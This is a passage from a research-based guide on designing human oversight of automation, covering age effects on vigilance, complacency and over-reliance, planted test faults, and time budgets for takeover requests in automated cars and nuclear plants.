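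The three age groups (18 to 29, 40 to 50 and 60 to 70) were about equally fast in the first half-hour. The oldest group had slowed by the second half-hour, while the other two did not clearly slow until the last. Over the whole session, the oldest group missed about 6 per cent of the changes and the youngest less than 1 per cent. The oldest group also pressed the button more often when nothing had changed, so greater caution about pressing it can't explain their misses.

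The participants' own reports did not reveal this. All groups felt equally tired afterwards, and the youngest felt the least attentive although they had performed best. Thackray and Touchstone suspected fatigue from visual search, because earlier experiments with sounds, or with pictures that needed no scanning, had mostly found no age difference. Another possible explanation they raised was that people with bifocals had been tilting their heads for two hours to read the screen. Each group had only 15 people, so the half-hour at which decline began is a rough guide. The volunteers were mostly students, housewives, office workers and retired military or civil-service staff, so trained controllers might keep up their performance for longer.

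Blurring the signal has a similar effect. In *Sustained-attention capacity in young and older adults* (1989), participants watched for a particular digit in a fast stream, at three levels of degradation. Older adults detected fewer targets than young adults, and their detection rate fell more over the watch, particularly when the digits were hardest to read. But sensitivity fell over time only at the worst level, and it fell in both age groups. Some of the older adults' extra decline may therefore have come from a growing reluctance to respond.

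The evidence on memory is weaker. The air traffic task required people to remember two altitude limits and search constantly, so either demand could have caused the trouble. Griew and Davis (1962) asked people to listen for three odd digits in a row, which requires remembering the last two, and found no difference in correct detections between people aged 19 to 31 and people aged 45 to 60. Because the older group was no older than 60, this result may not hold for people in their seventies.

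### Supervising a partly automated car

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared manual driving with level 2 driving. Overall mental workload was almost the same in both, but drivers looked away from the road about half a standard deviation more when the car was steering.

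Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for something else to do. Drivers' reports of workload fit this only partly. A boring task should feel lighter, but supervising felt clearly lighter only when drivers also had a secondary task. Drivers did more unrelated tasks during partial automation, but this result came mainly from three simulator samples. The seven on-road samples showed no clear difference.

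The average age of a study's drivers made no difference to these results, but this is a weak test because the averages ranged only from about 19 to 53. In the experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2022), for example, 26 participants with an average age of 19 either drove or supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes, and the two groups rated their overall workload about the same.

Several of the studies tracked attention with a detection response task, in which a small light, sound or vibration occurs every three to five seconds and the driver presses a button in response. In an on-road experiment with 71 drivers, Biondi and colleagues (2023) found that response times increased faster over time with automation than without it. In a one-hour simulator drive by Zhang and colleagues (2021), drivers with automation responded more slowly than manual drivers only after 40 minutes. McDonnell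 and colleagues (2023) instead found that responses sped up during automated driving on the road.

A slow button press can mean that the driver is either overloaded or no longer paying attention, so Vasta and Biondi recommend combining the button-press task with questionnaires or physiological measures. Glances are easier to interpret. Miller and Boyle (2019) found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer in the last part of a 40-minute supervised drive than in the first, but did not lengthen when people drove manually. However, glances can't show whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it, and some drivers look away because they trust a reliable system rather than because they are tired.

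### Designing the watch

The experiments mostly describe how attention fails and rarely compare remedies. The table's entries on who benefits are therefore inferences, and a designer should check them with the actual overseers.

| Choice | Whom it probably helps most | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter watches | People searching crowded displays, especially older ones | Detection times lengthen before the watch ends |
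| Breaks | People whose sensitivity falls during the watch | Detection after the break is no better than before it |
| Rotation to a different task | People who drift off during easy, monotonous watches | Faults slip through in the minutes after each change |
| Fewer items to inspect per minute | Slower readers, and anyone working with unclear images | Overseers still fall behind, or begin to look elsewhere between items |
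| Less to remember | People with weaker working memory | Overseers apply an outdated limit or ask what the limit is |
| Clearer alerts | People with poor sight or slow visual search | Overseers silence alerts without examining the fault |

**Length of watch.** Performance began to decline after about half an hour on Mackworth's clock, in the second half-hour for the oldest group at the air traffic display, and after 40 minutes in one of the driving simulators. For a demanding visual watch, 30 minutes is a sensible length to try first. In Robison and colleagues' study, older adults performed steadily for about that long on a simple display, so there is little basis for a fixed limit for everyone over 60.

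The designer should then measure how well each person detects faults throughout the watch, rather than ask how they feel. A reliable measurement needs many faults, because someone who detects 85 per cent of them has about a 20 per cent chance (0.85¹⁰) of catching all of the first ten and looking perfect. With 40 faults, that chance falls to about 0.15 per cent. Real faults are usually too rare for this, so the designer has to plant harmless test faults and combine results from several watches.

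**Breaks and rotation.** The resource account predicts that rest will help, and the mindlessness account predicts that a change of task may work as well. Moving an overseer from one crowded screen to another provides neither rest nor a real change of task. None of the experiments described here compared break schedules, so the best evidence will come from the workplace. A designer could assign 30-minute and 60-minute watches to the same people in random order and compare how many test faults they catch in the last ten minutes. Rotation adds a risk because the incoming person doesn't know what has been happening. Having both people watch together for a few minutes would reduce that risk.

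A short test before and after a shift may reveal who needs more rest. In *Body mass index (BMI) and forensic autopsy*, researchers gave people a five-minute clock test immediately before and after each autopsy they performed, and counted the additional misses. This compares each person with their own starting level, so a slow but steady overseer doesn't look impaired. The test could miss a problem if switching to a new activity makes people more alert.

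How fast items arrive for inspection matters separately from how often they are faulty. Vallesi and colleagues point to experiments in which age differences emerged when items arrived faster or were harder to see. Slowing the stream, or letting overseers set their own pace, should help people who need longer to read each item, but the watch may become monotonous if the stream is too slow. Test faults give overseers something to find, but a test must never hide a real fault.

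To reduce memory load, the display can show the permitted range beside each value, so that the overseer doesn't have to remember it. This suggestion is based more on common sense than on the vigilance experiments. The range is easy to add, but showing it beside every value can clutter the display and make searching harder. A compromise would be to show it only for values close to a limit.

An alert that appears in a fixed place, with strong contrast and a sound, removes much of the searching that slowed the oldest group in the air traffic experiment. It only helps with faults that the system can detect, so the designer should track misses separately for faults with and without an alert. If misses rise among the faults without one, overseers have probably stopped searching and are waiting for the sound. Showing people how well they are doing can also make them slower, as the title of *Performance-linked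 visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* indicates, so a running score should be shown during the break rather than during the watch.

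## Detecting and reducing over-reliance on automation

Some overseers are rested and could easily watch a machine but look away because it has almost never been wrong, so a break won't help. A designer has to work out how much checking the machine needs and then find out how much each person does.

### How complacency arises

Most later work builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants in a flight simulation kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and participants were supposed to notice. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. The constant group noticed about a third of the failures, and the alternating group noticed about four fifths.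 When participants only had to watch the gauges, whether reliability varied made no difference.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later research and concluded that complacency appears in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People tend to favour the manual tasks, which can be a reasonable strategy because those go wrong at once if neglected, while the automated task usually doesn't.

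Over-reliance also reinforces itself, because overseers who check less see fewer faults and so trust the system more. Suppose a system gets one item in 100 wrong and an overseer checks every tenth item. In a thousand items, the overseer will find only one of the ten faults on average. If nobody reports the other nine, the system seems to fail a tenth as often as it does. Some systems fail so rarely that even a careful overseer has almost no experience of failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of why people lose track of automated systems, mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of error.

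### Missing a fault without being complacent

Complacency means checking too seldom. A missed fault alone does not prove it, because someone who checks as often as they should will still miss a few. An experiment in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) shows how easily this can happen.

Participants operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square away from the edge of a box, while a system warned them of deer. They could hold down the space bar to see outside, but the arrow keys didn't work while they looked. The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was right in 229 of them. Its first ten errors were all false alarms for half of the participants and all missed deer for the other half. The eleventh error was of the opposite kind.

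People who had experienced false alarms learned to check the view when the alarm came on, and those who had found that the alarm missed deer learned to check while it was off. They caught 54 per cent of the errors they had learned to expect. Only 17 of 140 people (12 per cent) caught the eleventh error.

Most of the other 123 participants were probably not complacent. For someone in the false-alarm group, the eleventh error was the only missed deer in 180 quiet events. Participants lost one acre of their simulated land for every 15 seconds that the square spent at the edge. If they also lost one acre per collision, looking outside during a quiet event saved them 1/180 of an acre on average. They lost more than that if looking outside left the square at the edge for even a tenth of a second.

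The same reasoning gives a rough rule for any oversight task. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the item is faulty, d the chance that a check reveals the fault, L the loss it prevents and c the cost of the check. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a check reveals nine frauds in ten, and each check costs £1 of a clerk's time. If the average fraud costs £20,000, each check saves £18 and a clerk who skips it is complacent. If the average fraud costs £500, each check saves 45 pence and skipping it is sensible. The designer therefore has to set the required rate of checking before accusing anyone of falling short of it.

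Researchers record glances, clicks or the pages people open so that they can distinguish people who did not look from those who looked but failed to recognise the fault. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked eye movements and found that people who missed the automation's failures had looked less at the part of the screen where the failures appeared. Singh and colleagues (1997) found that moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not prevent complacency, so making a display easy to see does not guarantee that people will pay attention to it.

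Investigators of one fatal crash had video of where the overseer was looking. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concerns a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a lit road. According to the NTSB, the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, from Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for an extended period towards the place where she had put her phone.

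The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. They listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its inadequate measures against complacency as contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The company could review its operators' behaviour on earlier trips but rarely did. Such reviews can show that an operator is checking too little before a fault occurs, so a designer who records glances should also make someone responsible for reviewing the recordings.

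### Age and reliance

Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) found that older adults relied more than younger ones on an imperfect aid for managing medication. A popular explanation is that working memory declines with age, which may make it harder for people to compare the aid's answer with their own or keep track of its past mistakes. Later experiments have not consistently supported either the finding or the explanation.

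Vincenzi and Mouloua (1998), in *Monitoring automation failures*, gave 24 adults much the same flight tasks as in the 1993 experiment. How well people monitored the automated system differed significantly with age, and the researchers suggested that older and younger people may divide their attention differently between tasks. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

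Sanchez compared 60 people aged 18 to 24 with 60 aged 65 to 75 and found that the older group relied less on the alarms. They more often looked outside to check whether an alarm was genuine, although they rated the system as more trustworthy and reliable. They also took longer to learn which kind of error to expect. The older group still had more collisions, and their square reached the edge more often, particularly when the system tended to miss deer. A designer who counted only collisions might have wrongly concluded that the older participants were complacent.

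*Type of automation failure* (2004), an earlier thesis, also separates trust from behaviour. It reports a significant age difference in reliance but none in trust, and attributes the difference in reliance to how heavy the workload felt. If this is right, reducing a person's other tasks may change their reliance more than talking to them about trust would.

*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), a study at Clemson University, found no difference in complacent behaviour between 40 younger participants, aged 18 on average, and 42 older ones, aged 70 on average. Participants had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a map while monitoring a panel of changing call signs and clicking when their own appeared. A computer aid either listed the distances for all nine possible pairs or showed only the three best pairs.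 It was wrong in a fifth of the 160 trials.

Leidheiser inferred complacency from how much people's accuracy and speed depended on whether the aid was right. A complacent person does well when the aid is right, badly when it is wrong, and takes no extra time over its mistakes. By this measure, the two age groups hardly differed, and working memory did not predict complacency in either version of the analysis. But nobody did the task without an aid, so some wrong answers may have come from people who checked properly but made a mistake.

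The older participants also had 20 seconds for each trial, while the younger ones had 10. Both groups used about half of their time on average. The result therefore applies to older overseers who have enough time to check. With only 10 seconds, many of the older participants could not have finished, and the quickest way to finish would have been to accept the aid's suggestion.

### When more automation helps and when it harms

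Many researchers expect that the more of a person's thinking an aid does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it harms when it is wrong. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. For example, someone given a list of distances still has to compare them and may notice that one looks odd, while someone given only a recommendation has compared nothing and must start from the beginning if it turns out to be wrong.

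*The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) tested this with 43 younger and 40 older adults, who matched taxis with the nearest customers. The aid gave either an unordered list of distances, the three best matches or a single best match, and was wrong in a fifth of the trials. The table shows the results for the easier condition, with three taxis and three customers, alongside those of Leidheiser.

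| Experiment and aid | Participants | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leidheiser, list of all pairs | Younger | 63% | 40% |
| Leidheiser, list of all pairs | Older | 62% | 39% |
| Leidheiser, three best pairs | Younger | 80% | 44% |
| Leidheiser, three best pairs | Older | 73% | 44% |
| Textor, list of distances | Both groups | 69% | 73% |
| Textor, three best matches | Both groups | 78% | 75% |
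| Textor, single best match | Both groups | 88% | 64% |

The single recommendation gave the best results when it was right and the worst when it was wrong. Textor found no sign that this pattern was stronger in older adults. The pattern disappeared with six taxis and six customers.

Pak and colleagues (2016) had earlier found only half of the lumberjack effect in older adults. More automation helped them more when it was right but did not harm them more when it was wrong. Those with more working memory did better when the aid was right, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong. Textor suggests several possible reasons why more automation did not do more harm: the task may have been easy enough for people to recover from the aid's mistakes, the military setting may have discouraged them from using the aid, and the most automated version still offered several options.

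Textor's results count against the first of these reasons, because the harm appeared only when the task was easy. They fit the last reason well, because accuracy fell only when the aid reduced the choice to one, and not when it cut a list to the three best matches. The experiment by Pak and colleagues also found no harm from cutting a list to three, and Leidheiser's figures show no extra harm from presenting three options. A short list of candidates may therefore be a good compromise for overseers of any age, though the evidence comes from rather similar laboratory tasks.

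Whether a designer should accept the harm depends on how serious the mistakes are. In Textor's easier condition, people with the single recommendation were right in 83 per cent of all trials, compared with 70 per cent for those with the list. The list becomes the better choice only if an error when the aid is wrong is at least eight times as serious as an error when it is right. This could easily be true of a medical aid whose rare mistakes concern the sickest patients, but it is unlikely for a taxi company.

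### Whether questionnaires can find complacent people

A questionnaire would be a much cheaper way to find complacent overseers than recording their glances. The older standard questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, mostly concerns trust in particular machines, such as cash dispensers and autopilots. In Leidheiser's experiment, older adults scored higher on it than younger ones (46.8 against 43.1). Age accounted for 15.5 per cent of the variation in these scores but less than 1 per cent of the variation in complacent behaviour. An employer who screened applicants with this scale would have rejected older people more often without selecting overseers who were more careful.

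Merritt and colleagues (2019) developed a newer scale, which Textor also used. Some of its items concern handing work to a machine when busy, and others concern whether monitoring the machine is worth the effort. The two sets measure nearly unrelated attitudes (correlation 0.14). Among 475 online respondents, only the monitoring items were clearly related to how closely people expected to monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. People who thought monitoring was a waste of time expected to do less of it (correlation −0.38).

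A correlation of this size is too weak for decisions about individuals. If both scores follow bell curves, the fifth of people with the highest scores would include only about 37 per cent of the fifth who intend to monitor least, compared with 20 per cent if people were chosen at random. The scores probably predict actual monitoring less well, since people do not always do what they intend. Job applicants would also see at once which answers an employer wanted.

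*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports similar, more recent evidence from professionals. Seventeen US military aviators handled several cockpit-like tasks at once, with automation that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used the automation. They switched it on more often for tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, and followed its prompts more often when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. It also measured reliance in general rather than over-reliance.

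People's attitudes toward automation may even contradict their behaviour. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* contrasts experiments in which older adults trusted automation too much with surveys in which they had more negative opinions of self-driving cars. A questionnaire can help a supervisor decide whom to observe first or what to discuss in training, but only observing the person at work can justify removing them from the job.

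### Planting test faults

Test faults, which measure attention during a long watch, can also show why someone misses faults. For this the designer needs two kinds. Obvious faults, which anyone who looks will recognise, show how often a person looks. Subtle ones show whether the person recognises a fault after looking:

share of subtle faults caught = share looked at × share recognised after looking

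Suppose two overseers each catch 55 per cent of the subtle faults, but one catches 60 per cent of the obvious ones and the other 98 per cent. Assume that each looks at obvious and subtle cases equally often and always recognises an obvious fault when they look. The first then looks at 60 per cent of cases and recognises 92 per cent of the subtle faults in them, while the second looks at 98 per cent of cases but recognises only 56 per cent. The first overseer is able but complacent and needs a reason to look. The second is conscientious and needs training or a clearer display, and being told to be more careful would only frustrate them.

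Test faults may also keep people checking, because they make faults less rare. In Sanchez's experiment, people relied on the system less when its errors occurred throughout the hour than when they all came in the first half. This suggests spreading test faults over the whole working period. The tests should also include every important kind of fault, or overseers will learn to look only where test faults appear. Airport security services already use this method, projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

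The main risk of planting test faults is that overseers stop taking faults seriously. If one item in 10,000 has a real fault and the designer plants a test fault in one item in 200, about 98 per cent of the faults that overseers find will be tests. Overseers should therefore have to respond to each fault in full before learning whether it was real. Tests also take time, and slow overseers have the least to spare. In Sanchez's experiment, participants who also had to look out for missed deer controlled the square less well, and the older group's control worsened most. A designer should therefore measure how well overseers do their other tasks as well as how many test faults they catch.

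### Practising with failures

Letting people see a system make mistakes seems to reduce over-reliance more than telling them that it makes mistakes, though telling them is easier. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still did not check all of them.

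Warning people about a system's errors can change what they check without clearly making them check more. In *Check the box!*, a study of automated aids for choosing job applicants, 33 people received information about system errors and a control group of 28 did not. The informed group clicked on detailed pages 22 times on average, compared with 12 in the control group, but spent only about half as long on the less detailed pages. People within each group differed widely.

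Ordinary practice is not enough to prevent complacency, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, since experienced operators become complacent too. Practice with a machine that works well may teach people that checking is pointless. Training has to include failures, and people need different amounts of it. Sanchez gave everyone a five-minute session on the warning system, in which it gave one false alarm and missed one deer. Even the younger participants who encountered errors from the start took about half an hour of the main task to develop clear checking habits, and the older ones took longer. Training each person until they check reliably, rather than for a fixed time, would suit slow learners better and spare quick learners unnecessary practice.

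### Showing confidence or raw data

If an aid displays its confidence level, an overseer can save their effort for doubtful cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in a simulator with 30 flight instructors who used an aid for detecting ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence level change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more readily reversed a first response that was not working.

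A simple confidence display is easy for a weaker overseer to use, but it fails when it shows high confidence in a wrong answer. It may then make complacency worse, because the overseer sees no reason to check. Before relying on the display, a designer should test whether cases marked "90 per cent sure" are right about nine times in ten, and whether this also holds for unusual cases.

Raw data protects against confident mistakes because overseers can form their own judgement, but it also demands more of them. In Leidheiser's experiment, working memory accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in older adults' accuracy with the full list and 11 per cent with the three best pairs. It did not predict younger adults' accuracy with either. An overseer with more working memory may benefit from seeing everything at once, while someone with less may do better with a short list and a button that shows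 the data behind one item.

### Varying how much the machine does

Another remedy is to return the automated task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in the flight simulation, where participants had missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then looked after the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than people who had never taken the task back. The improvement was similar in a group where only those who had monitored poorly took over the gauges.

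The second version is attractive for a mixed group because it leaves good monitors alone. But it adds work for people who monitor poorly because they already have too much to do. For them, the manual period should fall at a quiet time, or a colleague should take over one of their other tasks. This version also requires everyone to be able to do the job by hand, and it is unsuitable where the automation is much safer than any person.

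Leidheiser suggests mixing higher and lower degrees of automation to limit dependence. For instance, an aid could usually recommend an option but sometimes show only the data. Leidheiser's experiment had no comparison group with an unchanging aid, so the benefit of mixing has not been shown. Ranes and colleagues give a reason for caution about reducing automation in general, since their aviators performed better the more they used it, even though it was sometimes wrong.

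### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Overseers cannot simply copy a machine's answer if they must first commit to their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. In their experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. The designs that reduced it most were also the least popular with participants. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average, so these methods may widen the gap between overseers.

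Having overseers record their own answer before they see the machine's recommendation works best for people who could do the task alone. A strong overseer's answer is an independent check on the machine, so a disagreement between the two is a good reason to look again. If a weaker overseer is often wrong, most disagreements will be false alarms, and the person may learn to defer to the machine every time. Such an overseer might instead record one or two observations before the recommendation appears, such as whether the payee on an invoice is a known supplier.

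The method is too slow for a driver with seconds to respond, and time-consuming even in an office. If an independent judgement takes a minute longer than a quick review, 100 cases a day will take an extra hour and 40 minutes. Requiring it for a random tenth of cases reduces this to ten minutes. The designer can also use the sample to measure over-reliance directly, by counting how often each person starts with the right answer and then abandons it because the machine disagrees.

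## Setting a time limit that the slowest overseers can meet

An alert overseer who checks the machine properly can still fail if the system allows too little time. A designer therefore has to decide how much time to allow and what the system will do for people who need longer.

### From takeover times to a time budget

A designer can build up a time budget in six steps:

1. Define the admitted population, meaning everyone who may do the job.
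2. Choose the share of takeovers that must succeed.
3. Estimate the takeover time within which that share of people respond.
4. Add the time they need for the corrective action.
5. Add time for conditions that the test left out.
6. Specify what the system does when someone is still too late.

Anyone with a valid licence may oversee an automated car sold to the public, including people in their eighties and people driving home after a night shift. This is a wider group than the volunteers in most experiments. In a control room, the overseers may be thirty trained employees, whom the employer can measure individually.

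The share of drivers who must respond in time depends on what happens when a response is late. If the car can stop safely on its own, a late response means an awkward stop in traffic, and 95 per cent may be enough. If a late response means a crash, even 99 per cent is too low, because a fleet of 100,000 cars that each make one request a week would produce about 52,000 late responses a year.

For the third step, take the figures that served earlier to show how far two age groups overlap. They come from Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*. The 37 younger and 39 older drivers each took over four times after reading aloud: in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. With the same log-normal curves as before, the time within which a given share of drivers respond is

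percentile = e^(μ + zσ)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the chosen share falls (1.645 for 95 per cent, 2.326 for 99 per cent and 3.090 for 99.9 per cent). For the older drivers, μ is 1.383 and σ is 0.407, so the 95th percentile is e^(1.383 + 1.645 × 0.407), or 7.8 seconds.

| Share who have taken over | Younger drivers, log-normal | Older drivers, log-normal | Older drivers, symmetrical bell curve |
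|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.0 s | 7.8 s | 7.4 s |
| 99% | 9.6 s | 10.3 s | 8.6 s |
| 99.9% | 13.8 s | 14.0 s | 10.0 s |

Liang and colleagues report that many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds. By this estimate, about 5 per cent of the younger group's takeovers and 8 per cent of the older group's would exceed that budget before the driver made a first input. In a population with equal numbers from both groups, 99 per cent would have taken over within about 10 seconds.

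These results depend on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, which describes the slowest responses. The last column uses the same average and standard deviation as the one before it, but assumes a symmetrical curve. The two columns differ by less than half a second at the 95th percentile and by 4 seconds at the 99.9th. There are too few data to tell which curve is right, because the older group made only 156 takeovers and the slowest one per cent of those is one or two drives. Neither curve allows for a driver who has fallen asleep and never responds. If that happens in one takeover in 50, no time budget, however long, will be enough for 99 per cent of takeovers.

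The time budget used in the test also affects the result, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. Li and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which drivers braked after an average of 2.06 seconds when they had a budget of 5 seconds, and 3.10 seconds when they had 7. The drivers in the 2018 experiment had 20 seconds, so some of the slow responses may have come from drivers who weren't hurrying. A designer who calculates a budget from such data should repeat the test with that budget and expect the percentile to shift.

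### Time to act, and conditions the test left out

Although most of the drivers in the 2018 experiment took over with more than 15 seconds to spare, Li and colleagues counted 75 collisions and critical encounters (a time to collision below 1.5 seconds). Fifty of these occurred in fog, 23 in snow, and only two in clear weather or rain.

When the request to take over came, the drivers could not see the stationary car 536 metres ahead on the simulated motorway. Visibility was 200 metres in snow and 100 metres in fog. A driver who kept to 60 mph in fog would first have seen the car 3.7 seconds before hitting it. The request did not mention a stopped car, so for most of the 20 seconds the drivers had no sign of anything to steer around.

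| Weather | Visibility | Time from first sight to impact at 60 mph | Estimated 95th percentile of takeover time, younger drivers | Estimated 95th percentile of takeover time, older drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 20 s (visible from the start) | 4.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Rain | 400 m | 14.9 s | 5.4 s | 7.6 s |
| Snow | 200 m | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Fog | 100 m | 3.7 s | 9.0 s | 8.2 s |

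The percentiles in the table are log-normal estimates from the published averages and standard deviations. In fog, the younger drivers were still slightly faster on average (4.24 against 4.36 seconds), but their times varied more, so the slowest younger drivers were probably slower than the slowest older ones. This difference could be chance, since each group had only about 40 people, but it is another reason not to give extra time based on age.

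Takeover time is a poor measure of how long people need to finish the job. On average, drivers signalled their lane change 8.8 seconds after the request in clear weather and 18.8 seconds after it in fog. On the motorway in fog the average was 21 seconds, by which time a car at constant speed would have hit the obstacle. In the 2019 paper, older drivers who had been reading signalled after 10.09 seconds and younger ones after 7.41, each more than twice that group's average takeover time. Because there were no collisions, Li and colleagues concluded that 20 seconds was sufficient. Their clear-weather results in the two papers agree to within a hundredth of a second for samples of the same size and ages, so the papers probably describe the same drives and should not count as independent findings.

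The best way to allow for the corrective action is to time each takeover from the request until the danger is over, and to take the percentile of those total times. Adding the 99th percentile of the takeover time to the 99th percentile of the manoeuvre time usually makes the time limit too long, because people who are slow to take over are not always slow to carry out the manoeuvre.

The fifth step is to account for the ways the test was easier than the job. In the 2018 experiment, the simulator could not reproduce slippery roads in snow or rain. The car had been driving itself for only one minute before the takeover request. The participants knew that someone would assess their driving, and the researchers had told them to take over as soon as the request came. Each of these probably made takeovers faster or safer than they would be on a real winter journey.

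Suppose a designer starts with the 10 seconds that cover 99 per cent of the mixed group, then adds 4 seconds for a slow lane change and 3 for slippery roads and unprepared drivers, for a total of 17 seconds. The 4 and the 3 are made-up figures. At 100 km/h the car travels 472 metres in 17 seconds, so it has to detect the problem from at least that far away.

### How nuclear engineers size the margin

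The 3 seconds in this example are a guess, but nuclear engineers have a more careful way to estimate such a figure. During a fire at a US nuclear plant, operators may have to leave the control room and work valves and circuit breakers by hand to bring the reactor to a stable shutdown state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) describes how the regulator's staff can judge whether operators have enough time to do this.

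The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes within the available time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can do it dependably under somewhat varying conditions.

Engineers first calculate the time available, from the first sign that the action is needed until harm would occur if nobody acted. They assume a fire that damages equipment quickly, or otherwise allow for variation between fires. An established crew then demonstrates the action. The time required includes confirming and locating the fire, finding the right procedure, fetching tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it has responded. A driving experiment that measures only the time until the driver first moves the wheel leaves out most of the equivalent steps.

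The plant must then show that more time is available than the crew needed. Part of the extra time covers conditions that are hard to reproduce in a demonstration, such as smoke, a stiff handwheel, a locked door or water on the floor. Another part covers differences between individuals and crews. The guide lists physical size and strength, memory, emotional response to smoke, discomfort in a breathing mask, sensitivity to time pressure and how well a team works together. According to the guide, the plant need not assume that trained staff differ greatly in these respects, but it should check this for the action in question. There should also be enough time to recover from an initial slip.

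Plants have too few crews to measure a 99th percentile, so the regulator asked experts. In 2004, a panel of six estimated how long each step in a set of actions that took 24 minutes in a demonstration would take in a real fire. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. For a harder case, they added 11 to 28 minutes to a base time of 32 minutes. Of the added time, 5 to 13 minutes were for differences between people and crews, a more than twofold range even though the experts had discussed the same scenario.

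The panel settled on a margin of at least a factor of 2, so an action that takes 20 minutes in a demonstration needs 40 minutes available. The margin was meant for a new rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later abandoned, and the guide says that plants don't always have to show a factor of 2. The panel also required the demonstration to be hard, with people starting from far away and wearing breathing apparatus if they might need it. The plant was not to pick its most recently trained crew and let it rehearse.

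The factor of 2 can be too small for other kinds of oversight. For the drivers in the 2018 experiment, doubling the median takeover time would cover about 93 per cent of the younger group's takeovers and 96 per cent of the older group's. Covering 99 per cent would require multiplying the median by 3.0 for the younger group and 2.6 for the older, before adding anything for slippery roads. Trained crews probably vary less than members of the public, partly because one crew member can make up for another's delay. The right factor therefore depends on how much the overseers differ, and a designer who has measured this should use the measurement.

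A related US standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984), set time tests for deciding whether a person should have a task at all. If an action failed them, designers had to automate it or redesign the system. The guide quotes the 1994 edition as saying that operators should in practice be able to act correctly in less time than the criteria specify. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the intervals were minimums that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could rely on an operator. They were not targets for procedures or training.

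The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) also covers validating and tracking time limits. Limits need tracking because one that was adequate when engineers calculated it can become too short as staff, equipment and procedures change. A car's time limit can also become too short if the carmaker alters the warning sound or allows a new kind of video on the central screen.

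### What the driving rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives drivers a fixed minimum of ten seconds before the car may begin to stop by itself (a "minimum risk manoeuvre"). About 1 per cent of takeovers in the 2018 experiment would have come later than that, according to the log-normal estimate (0.8 per cent for the younger drivers and 1.2 per cent for the older). Ten seconds is therefore reasonable for drivers like these, though it leaves a slow driver little time to look around before the car begins to brake.

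The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h, so the car must plan much further ahead to allow the same ten seconds. During the stop, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². Driving for ten seconds and then stopping this way takes about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. A car can plan for a motorway exit at that distance but not for a fallen load, so the regulation also requires it to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

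UN working groups have since drafted a more general regulation on automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to support their designs with a documented safety case. A calculation like the one above would fit naturally in that case, with its assumptions about the tail stated openly.

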